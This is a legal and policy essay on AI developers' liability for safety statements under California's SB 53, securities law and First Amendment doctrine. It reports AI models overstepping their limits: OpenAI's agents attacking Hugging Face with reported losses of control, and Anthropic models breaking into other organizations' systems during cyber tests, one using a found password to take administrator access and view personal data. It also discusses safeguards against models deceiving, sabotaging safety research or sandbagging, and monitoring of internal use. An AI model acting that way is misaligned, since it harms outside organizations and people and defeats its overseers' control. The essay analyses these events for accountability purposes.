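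The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered further safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. It conceded in a note in the system card that the framework's wording could "give the impression" that the safeguards applied to any internal use of a High model, whatever its autonomy. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

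OpenAI needed this interpretation because it did not claim that its protections for internal use were sufficient without it. It monitored the model's work inside the company, but not in real time, and acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on internal safeguards.

OpenAI's position also depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this, and it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

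The system card contains evidence for both sides. A US government testing center saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis, but the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks. OpenAI was also more cautious about cyber capability than about long-range autonomy. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise.

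Critics denied that the framework was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of calling its criteria unclear instead of admitting that it had not followed them. OpenAI's concession makes the Midas Project's reading hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

To decide whether OpenAI had complied, a judge would have to choose between the readings. In the state's favor, American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the California Legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. OpenAI could answer that even if its note changed the framework, it published the change and its reasons immediately. The state would reply that putting a note deep in a system card is not publishing a new framework "clearly and conspicuously."

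OpenAI would have a better defense against a charge of making a false statement than against a charge of noncompliance, and it could defeat the first even if it lost on the second. The system card's introduction said that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which some readers would take to mean all of them. But the same document disclosed how OpenAI interpreted the requirement, and the good-faith exception would protect that interpretation if it was sincere and reasonable.

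The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The argument about autonomy returned in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). He also thought a plain reading of the framework put the model at "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But he conceded that the exploits used against Hugging Face might not meet the definition, which referred to exploits "of all severity levels".

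### The incentive to write vague frameworks

A company that must follow its published safety framework has a reason to commit to less. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a lawyer advising xAI today might well tell it to leave out the 50% limit. Pao and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, recommend that companies check public statements for words like "all" and "every" and generally prefer nontechnical language, because it is harder to measure against a definition.

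Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which in her account defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. It kept its more detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary. An outside auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the compliance document, because the document contains few commitments that Anthropic could break.

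In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document for regulators, but this one is more specific. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk and give it a tier from one to three for each, with safeguards that depend on the tier. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

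OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to evaluate the models, as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices match regulators' requirements. This complaint looks easier to prove than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework, and if it assigned them privately, it may have broken SB 53's separate duty to publish summaries of its assessments. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness evaluations were those assessments, but the Midas Project says they do not cover loss of control, one of the four risks.

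Defenders of these laws can point out that a framework must address certain subjects, including risk thresholds and plans for securing model weights. But SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, without setting a minimum standard, so a threshold that no model will reach might satisfy the text. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers this flexibility arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she would give the job to an independent body like the one that sets American accounting standards.

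SB 53 partly addresses the problem of two-document systems. Its ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including its statements about a voluntary policy. Anthropic might be free to depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it could not lawfully tell the public it was following the policy while ignoring it. A developer could avoid this legal risk by saying less, although it would still have to publish its assessments with each new model.

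The penalties do little to discourage a deliberate breach. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion when Gallagher wrote, so the $1 million maximum was equivalent to a $1 fine for a household worth $730,000. A court could count several violations in one release, but it would have to count a great many for the total to be large relative to the company's value.

### Using SB 53 through the UCL

SB 53 provides for penalties but does not mention an injunction against a developer that ignores its framework. A judge might still be able to order the developer to follow its framework under the UCL, whose "unlawful" prong lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as unfair competition. Lawyers call this borrowing, and it would also give the state a remedy against smaller frontier developers that make false statements.

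The attorney general can very probably borrow SB 53 in this way, since it preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". Private plaintiffs have a plausible but weaker argument. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a grocery chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal statute the company borrowed gave private parties no right to sue. SB 53 reserves only its civil penalty for the attorney general. A developer would respond that the Legislature meant to leave all enforcement of frameworks to the attorney general. Voters have also tightened the requirements for private UCL suits since 1998.

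The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the UCL and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The alleged breach of OpenAI's internal policies could also violate SB 53, however. If the policy is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might reply that by July the law required it to follow only the Frontier Governance Framework. The state could answer that OpenAI cannot call the older document the foundation of its approach and also treat it as optional.

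### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts) it. The Trump administration has supported preemption, but Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state AI regulation. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed another preemption attempt in a defense bill, according to California Attorney General Bonta's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month, Bonta objected when the Federal Communications Commission began considering whether it could preempt state AI laws. President Trump also signed an executive order that month directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

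On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks, as Gallagher notes. New York finalized the RAISE Act a week later, and OpenAI was still asserting its compliance with SB 53 in September. If Congress preempted only laws written specifically for AI, it would remove the duty to publish and follow a framework but might leave in place the UCL's general ban on misleading the public.

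## Safety statements made to investors

Even if Congress preempted every state AI law, AI companies would still have to tell investors the truth, because securities law is mostly federal. Its main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers statements connected with the sale of any security, including shares in a private start-up. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter but covers only registration statements, which companies file with the SEC before they sell shares to the public.

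Section 11 became important for frontier AI developers in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its own IPO in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

To win damages under Rule 10b-5, an investor must prove that:

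1. the defendant made a false or misleading statement about a material fact;
2. the defendant acted with "scienter", meaning intent to deceive or recklessness;
3. the statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security;
4. the investor relied on it;
5. the investor lost money;
6. the falsehood caused the loss.

Scienter is often the hardest of these elements to prove. Recklessness means something close to consciously ignoring an obvious problem, so carelessness is not enough. The investor's complaint must also describe facts that make a guilty explanation at least as convincing as an innocent one, normally before she can demand the company's documents. Reliance is easier to prove for publicly traded shares, because courts usually presume that the market price reflected the false statement. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss when it sues.

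Under Section 11, a buyer need only show that the registration statement contained a material untruth when it took effect, or left out a material fact that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. If an engineer sincerely gives the company's lawyers a wrong account of how it monitors its models, and the lawyers put that account in the registration statement, the engineer's sincerity would help the company under Rule 10b-5 but not under Section 11.

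The sums at stake can be very large. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If a false safety claim in its registration statement came to light and the price fell to $70, the loss on those shares would be $12.7 billion, whereas the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But Section 11 only compensates losses below the offering price. Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day, and someone who bought at $100 before a fall to $90 could recover nothing under it. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which gets harder once insiders sell theirs. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

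### Why investors can be an easier audience

A fact is material to investors if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information about the company. A risk to strangers can meet this test even if shareholders care only about the value of their shares. If a developer's agents attack a hospital, the developer may face lawsuits, lose contracts and attract new regulation, all of which make its shares less valuable. A chatbot subscriber doesn't bear those losses. Investors can also point to the change in the share price on the day the truth came out, whereas the FTC might need a survey to show that a safety claim affected consumers.

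This argument is weaker for the worst risks. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would every other investment, so a purely financial investor has little reason to pay less for Anthropic's. The share price may depend more on the chance of a $2 billion lawsuit than on the chance of extinction. The argument is stronger for disasters that the stock market would survive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

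### The SEC's cases and investors' suits

The SEC has brought several AI-washing cases. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to pick investments, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In January 2025, Presto Automation settled charges that it had overstated how well its AI took drive-through orders without human help. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising over $42 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors allegedly completed them by hand.

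These cases concern claims about what a product could do, not about whether it was safe. The false claim in the Presto and Nate cases was allegedly that no people were doing the work. An AI developer might be more tempted to make the opposite false claim, that people supervise its agents when software does nearly all the supervising.

Investors sue more often than the SEC does. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. All 15 included claims under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and one also had a Section 11 claim. These suits made up 13% of the main category of filings but 73% of the fall in market value, which Cornerstone measures at the end of the period each suit covers.

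Cornerstone sorts these suits by the defendant's business, so its figures do not show how many concern safety and how many concern capability. Seven involved AI development, five involved data centers, and none involved autonomous vehicles, which had been the subject of four suits from 2020 to 2025. Safety and capability are hard to separate in the autonomous vehicle suits, since a car that cannot recognize a child is both incapable and unsafe.

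### *Shamoon v. GM*

The most useful ruling for AI safety is about self-driving cars. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise recalled its fleet, and investors sued. Because Cruise was once worth about $30 billion, more than half of GM's market value, the investors could easily argue that its technology was material.

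Judge Shalina Kumar ruled in March 2025 on which claims could proceed. Her opinion, in FindLaw's copy of *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, considers several descriptions of the same cars separately:

| What executives said | Ruling at this stage |
| --- | --- |
| "Fully driverless" | Dismissed, because investors would take it to mean no driver in the car |
| "The human out of the loop" | Plausibly false, but dismissed for lack of scienter |
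| "Level 4" autonomy | Plausibly false; the claim proceeded against Cruise and two executives |
| "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed, because the investors gave no comparison with human drivers |

The investors alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar held that this did not make "fully driverless" false. GM had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the vehicle, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators.

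The term "Level 4" was different because an engineering society had defined it. A Level 4 car must do all the driving itself within the conditions it is designed for, and must bring itself to a stable stop when it cannot continue. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time and that cars regularly got stranded in traffic. If so, the cars plausibly failed both requirements.

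AI developers also use technical labels, such as Anthropic's "ASL-3" and OpenAI's "High", but they write the definitions themselves. Kumar's reasoning on "fully driverless" suggests that a court would accept a company's own definition if the company had explained it consistently. An investor would have a much better case if the developer claimed to meet an outside standard and didn't. By analogy with the ruling on "safer than a human driver", investors challenging a claim such as "our model is safer than its rivals" would need evidence about the rivals.

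The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says the court declined to dismiss the claim over the "human out of the loop" statement. That is true only of the opinion's section on falsity. Kumar dismissed the claim a few pages later because the investors hadn't shown that Dan Ammann, the Cruise chief executive who made the statement, had seen data contradicting it.

The claim about "Level 4" also failed against GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, for lack of scienter. She chaired Cruise's board, talked with Ammann weekly, and received quarterly reports on the technology, but the complaint didn't show that she knew how often remote operators took control. Kyle Vogt, Ammann's successor, allegedly received monthly reports on how often they did, as well as calls "almost every night" about malfunctioning cars. An AI company's chief executive might be safer from a fraud claim if she reads only general updates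 about safety testing. She can't refuse to look, though, because ignoring several obvious warnings is reckless.

Kumar also let a claim proceed over what Cruise told the press after the crash. Cruise had given reporters a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. It argued that its statements to the press had nothing to do with GM's shares. Kumar disagreed, because analysts who value GM would have considered press reports about a business so important to the company. Under that reasoning, an interview about AI safety can be a statement to investors even if nobody mentions shares.

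A judge has since narrowed the case by dismissing the remaining claims against GM and its top executives in February 2026, and investors were seeking permission to proceed as a class a few months later, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Kumar had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, so her opinion establishes what they had to allege but does not establish what Cruise did.

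### When regulators hear a different story

Cruise had told some regulators about the dragging while the public still believed that the car had simply stopped. Nobody disputed that Cruise's statements after the crash were misleading, so Kumar didn't need the regulators' records to establish falsity. She considered Cruise's dealings with regulators when she turned to scienter, and she saw no legitimate reason for Cruise to have withheld the full video from some of them. Pao and colleagues read the opinion too broadly when they write that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark and found the gap between it and Cruise's public statements sufficient to support both falsity and scienter.

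Regulatory records may therefore be most valuable as evidence of what a company knew. If a developer reports an escaped agent to California on Monday and its chief executive tells investors on Wednesday that no agent has ever escaped, that statement will be hard to pass off as an honest mistake. State reporting duties will produce many more such records. Some will also reach directors, and a quarterly summary of employees' warnings about catastrophic risk would be much more damaging than the progress reports Barra received.

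However, investors may not see those records in time. Companies give many of them to regulators in confidence, and investors generally can't demand a company's documents until a judge has let the suit proceed. The GM investors relied on former employees, press reports, complaints to California's motor vehicle agency, and a law firm's investigation that Cruise published. Without a whistleblower, a judge might never let a suit over secret safety failures proceed.

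A mismatch can also arise without concealment. Pao and colleagues give the example of a company whose published report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If its chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting across all its customers' AI systems, the report makes that claim look false.

### Four defenses

A company accused of misleading investors about safety could argue that its statement was puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had praised its own integrity and compliance before regulators sanctioned it for serious failures in its Medicare business. A federal appeals court called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery". Most general statements of commitment to safety would probably not support a suit for the same reason.

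The company might argue instead that it was giving an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what investors would expect. For example, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. Similarly, "we believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that somebody tested them.

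A company can also argue that it only stayed silent. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, although a half-truth does. The Court's example of a half-truth was a child who tells his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake. A developer that says it "tests models in sandboxes", knowing that agents have repeatedly escaped, is making a similar statement, while one that never mentions its sandboxes is staying silent. Silence is less safe in a registration statement, because SEC rules require the company to discuss the main risks of the investment.

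A 1995 law gives public companies a safe harbor for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings or that the speaker did not actually know were false. It does not cover statements about the present, such as "we monitor every agent". Congress also excluded IPOs, so Anthropic cannot use the safe harbor for forecasts in its registration statement, though it may be able to use it for similar forecasts on later earnings calls. Even without the safe harbor, courts can decide under an older doctrine that specific warnings kept a forecast in a prospectus from being misleading.

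### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic made its IPO filing public on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A Section 11 suit would depend on the version that took effect on November 18, including any changes Anthropic made after October.

The vaguest safety statement in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is on the cover, where the company calls its status as a public benefit corporation "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. After *Singh*, a suit over that phrase would probably fail. The cover also contains facts that investors can check. A trust of people with no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of the board, while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of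 the votes on most other matters.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, an investor might argue that Anthropic exaggerated the trust's independence. But Anthropic wrote only that the trust is "intended to operate as an independent body", and it disclosed the founders' voting power on the same page, so the investor would find it difficult to claim that the statement was a half-truth.

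Anthropic's account of its own incidents would be easier to test. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Mills reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. A company that had barely looked could truthfully say the same. Under *Omnicare*, investors could reasonably assume that Anthropic had investigated properly, and they might have a claim if it had examined the records of only one model. The count of four would also be misleadingly low if Anthropic knew on November 18 that a fifth model had done the same.

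Anthropic wrote more cautiously about extinction, saying that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor could argue that "concerns have been raised" is a half-truth when the chief executive's estimate is that high.

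This is a reasonable criticism of Anthropic's candor, but it would make a poor lawsuit, because Amodei gave his estimate in public and so investors already had it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic employee had also put the odds of extinction above 10%. The investor would also have to show that omitting the estimate affected the share price, which is difficult for a risk that would wipe out every other investment too.

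Other developers face the same rules. SpaceX could be liable under Section 11 for any material misstatement about xAI's safety practices in its registration statement. In September, lawyers were working on a listing for OpenAI, according to Semafor. If OpenAI files, it will have to decide how to describe the attack on Hugging Face, the reported losses of control and California's suit. A careless assurance about its sandboxes could make it liable for billions of dollars if it appeared in a registration statement rather than on a web page.

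### Whether frank warnings protect a company

A specific warning protects a company against the claim that it hid what it warned about. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares after it disclosed its models' break-ins can hardly claim that the company concealed them. Broad warnings offer less protection, especially when they describe something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook told investors that improper access to its data could harm its business. According to the investors who sued, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused users' data. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it.

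Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from this. The company wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). If it had written only that people "may" circumvent them, its position would have been much like Facebook's. Even the better wording has limits, because readers would probably take it to refer to incidents like those in the filing, not to a stolen model or an escape that lasted for weeks.

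The same admissions can become evidence against Anthropic when it makes other statements about safety. It told investors that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned might decline. If an executive later tells analysts that Anthropic's monitoring catches every dangerous action, investors can use the filing to argue that he knew this was untrue. Barra avoided liability over "Level 4" because there was no evidence that she had seen the damaging facts. A chief executive has to sign the registration statement, so Amodei could not easily argue that he was unaware of the risks described in it.

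Regulators can use the filing too. The FTC could compare Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" slogan with the company's admission there that its safeguards are incomplete. Anthropic would answer that it published both statements, but few subscribers read a 300-page prospectus before signing up.

Companies still have good reason to be frank in a registration statement, because a material omission there can make them liable without proof of intent. The danger comes mostly from later statements that are more reassuring than the filing. Anthropic's lawyers can review every sentence of a prospectus, but they have much less control over what its executives say in interviews, which may count as statements to investors after *Shamoon*.

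## Free speech limits on safety-claim suits

The First Amendment lets the government punish a company for a false advertisement, but it strongly protects arguments about public policy. AI companies often advertise their products and argue about policy in the same document. A state or subscriber who sues over a safety claim will therefore usually want to show that the claim is "commercial speech", a category whose boundaries the US Supreme Court has never clearly defined.

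### Why false advertising gets no protection

At its core, commercial speech proposes a commercial transaction. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a court reviewing a restriction on it asks:

1. whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading;
2. whether the government has a substantial interest at stake;
3. whether the restriction directly advances that interest;
4. whether the restriction is no more extensive than necessary, which later cases relaxed to a "reasonable fit".

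A false or inherently misleading claim fails at the first step, so the state can ban it outright. If the claim is only potentially misleading, the state can't ban it completely when a narrower remedy, such as a disclaimer, would work. A judge might have to let a developer keep calling its model "safe" if a sentence about what the developer tested would clear up the confusion.

Restrictions on the content of noncommercial speech face strict scrutiny, which means the government must use the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling goal. Even some false statements on public questions are protected, because people who feared a lawsuit over every mistake would also avoid saying true things.

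The California Supreme Court gave several reasons in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) for treating sellers more strictly than other speakers. A seller can easily check claims about its own product, and its desire for profit will keep it talking even if the law punishes its errors. The government's power to regulate sales also extends to speech closely tied to them. The first reason applies well to a claim that a sandbox has no internet access, but poorly to an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check.

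The Supreme Court's main guidance on borderline cases is *Bolger* (1983). A condom maker had mailed pamphlets, some of which discussed venereal disease and family planning. The pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to products, and the company had an economic motive. The Court said that none of these factors was enough alone, but together they strongly suggested commercial speech. It did not say that all three must always be present. It also warned that a company can't protect a false product claim by attaching it to a public issue.

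### *Kasky v. Nike*

In 1996 and 1997, news reports accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying and abusing their workers. Nike responded in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. It said the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were safe from physical and sexual abuse. It also bought full-page advertisements to publicize a report it had commissioned, which found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

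Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and false advertising law. Two lower courts ruled for Nike on free speech grounds, but the California Supreme Court reversed 4–3 in May 2002.

Under Justice Kennard's majority opinion, whether speech is commercial depends on the speaker, the audience and the content. Normally, the speaker sells goods or services, the audience is customers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters, and the content is factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales. Nike's letters easily met this test, since universities buy a lot of athletic shoes. In one letter to a newspaper, Nike encouraged readers to remember "during the shopping season" that it led its industry in improving factory conditions.

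Kennard counted statements about how a company makes its products as statements about the products. A developer's statements about how it tests and contains its models seem to count too, at least for models it sells.

Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. Kennard replied that advertisers often do, and cited a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court let the FTC act against an egg producers' association for denying that any evidence linked eggs to heart disease. She concluded that Nike's views on globalization had full protection, but its description of conditions in its factories did not.

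Justice Chin, in dissent, thought this put Nike at a disadvantage in the debate. The First Amendment fully protected critics who accused Nike of running sweatshops, while Nike risked liability for any factual error. He also thought Nike couldn't discuss its labor policy without discussing its factories, so a court should protect the whole statement. Justice Brown, dissenting separately, wrote that Nike's labor practices "*are* the public issue". She wanted the US Supreme Court to develop a more nuanced approach that would let businesses join public debates while limiting consumer fraud.

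Chin's complaint about fairness is serious, because the UCL can penalize an honest mistake. But Nike could find out what its suppliers paid their workers far more easily than its critics could. The majority has the better argument about facts within a company's control, though its argument is weaker when even the company can't establish the facts.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it on June 26, 2003, in one unsigned sentence. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Nike commercial speech appeal* (2003), Justice Stevens explained that the California courts had not finished with the case and that the parties lacked standing to appeal. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have decided the case because he expected such suits to discourage companies from speaking. The New York Times reported that he particularly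 objected to suits by "purely ideological" private plaintiffs. That objection is much weaker when an attorney general sues.

Nike settled in September 2003, so no court decided whether it had lied. (The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky* reports that both sides stipulated the campaign was deceptive, but Kennard's opinion calls the point disputed.) The California ruling still stands and binds the San Francisco court hearing the state's suit against OpenAI, but it does not bind courts outside California.

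### A product page, a safety framework and an essay

Suppose a developer's sales page says that its agents "run in sealed environments under constant monitoring". This is commercial speech under both *Bolger* and *Nike*, and the First Amendment will not protect it if it is false. Szóka and colleagues' objection to policing accuracy claims has little force here, because a court can determine whether an environment was sealed without judging anything the model writes. They accept a similar distinction in *Rodale Press* (1967), where the FTC challenged the advertising for a health encyclopedia but not the encyclopedia's contents.

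A safety framework is a closer case. The developer is a commercial speaker, and much of the framework describes the developer's own operations. But the framework isn't an advertisement, and many of its readers are researchers and officials. The company would say it wrote the document to manage risk, not to win customers. Under Kennard's opinion, a message aimed mainly at buyers remains commercial even if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that buyers were an intended audience, such as a link from the sales page or an instruction to sales staff to mention the framework. The court expressly left open what happens when one of the three elements is only partly met.

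Large developers could also argue that California's SB 53 requires them to publish a framework, which necessarily mixes facts about their operations with judgments about risk. Kennard held that commercial and noncommercial messages are "inextricable" only if the law or practical necessity forces a speaker to combine them, and no law had made Nike write about its factories and globalization together. The argument might protect some of a developer's judgments about risk. It would be a weak defense for a false statement that a test had taken place, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to write anything untrue.

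Suppose the company's chief executive publishes an essay arguing that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction and that governments should license large models. Both the estimate and the proposal are opinions on public questions, so they have full protection even if they improve readers' opinion of the company. But if the essay adds that "we already monitor every test run", a California court could treat that sentence separately, as one did with Nike's claims about wages. The court would consider whether the essay appeared in a policy journal or in an email to subscribers.

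SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on any commercial purpose, so it could apply to the essay as well. That breadth may be a constitutional weakness. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, which shows that even a knowingly false statement can keep some First Amendment protection. SB 53 also allows penalties for sincere but unreasonable statements. A developer fined over a careless sentence in a policy essay would have a much better First Amendment defense than one fined over its sales page.

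### Testimony to Congress

If the same executive tells a Senate committee that the company monitors every test run, she can also rely on the right to petition the government. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, people are generally not liable for trying to persuade officials to act. The doctrine is named after the first two Supreme Court cases on the subject, decided in 1961 and 1965, according to an FTC staff report. In the first, the Court held that railroads did not violate antitrust law by running a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Courts have since applied the doctrine to many other kinds of claim.

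The doctrine doesn't cover statements that were never meant to influence the government. Courts disagree about whether it protects lies that were meant to do so. The Supreme Court excused the railroads even though their campaign was partly deceptive. But in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that neither the doctrine nor the First Amendment protects deliberate falsehoods. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, complained in a brief about Merck's mumps vaccine that the Third Circuit had extended the protection even to knowing misrepresentations made to adjudicators.

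Even after *Philip Morris*, it is unclear whether the Senate testimony could support a deception suit. The trial judge had excluded six statements because they were testimony to Congress, and the D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether she was right, since the government had plenty of other evidence. An honest mistake in testimony would probably be safe from a deception suit, and in some courts a deliberate lie might be too, though lying to Congress can be a crime.

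The company would lose most of this protection if it put a clip of the testimony on its sales page, because it would be using the testimony to persuade customers. It would also struggle to argue that its safety framework was a petition to the government. Pledges to governments are harder to classify, because a company may offer them partly to discourage regulation.

### The tobacco companies' scientific controversy

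*Philip Morris* is also the leading example of a court treating public statements about disputed science as fraud. The government sued cigarette makers in 1999 under RICO, a federal law against racketeering. After a trial, the judge found that they had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about smoking, including through press releases and television interviews. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

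The companies' best argument was that their statements about secondhand smoke were good-faith opinions, and that scientists had reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's 1986 report. The court replied that what mattered was what the companies themselves knew. In 1980, for example, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper on airway damage in nonsmokers and called it "an excellent piece of work which could be very damaging" to the industry. The industry's trade group publicly attacked a 1981 study over a statistical error, though its own consultants said the group knew there was no such error.

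An AI developer would be in similar legal trouble if its biologists repeatedly found that a model gave substantial help with weapons while its executives told customers there was no evidence of this. Disagreement among outside experts about the danger would not protect the developer.

A worrying memo is still not enough to prove fraud, because somebody who made, ordered or approved the statement must have had fraudulent intent. The court doubted that a company can have that intent merely because its employees' combined knowledge contradicts what it says. But a judge may infer intent when a company's research and internal memos consistently support one conclusion and a senior executive states the opposite, even if nobody can prove that the executive read the memos.

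The decision also helps plaintiffs on materiality. The court thought a reasonable smoker would care about the danger to "friends, family, and others who may be exposed". This supports the view that harm to others can matter to a buyer, although here the buyer's own smoking would cause the harm.

A critic in Reason argued that the evidence did not show tobacco executives privately accepted that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer or heart disease. He compared the companies' court-ordered statements to making an oil company that questions global warming announce that Al Gore is right. His concern is reasonable for AI, since a developer's researchers may disagree widely about extinction risk, and a plaintiff could probably find at least one alarming email. A court should be much more reluctant to infer fraud from that email than from years of consistent test results.

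### Statutes that let defendants dismiss suits early

Many states have "anti-SLAPP" laws that let defendants raise free speech defenses at the start of a suit, because winning on those grounds after years of litigation is expensive. The laws target "strategic lawsuits against public participation", such as a developer's suit against neighbors who oppose its building permit. In California, a defendant first shows that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning. The plaintiff must then show that she will probably win, generally without obtaining the defendant's documents. If she fails, she usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees, a risk that a subscriber suing over a $20 subscription might not take.

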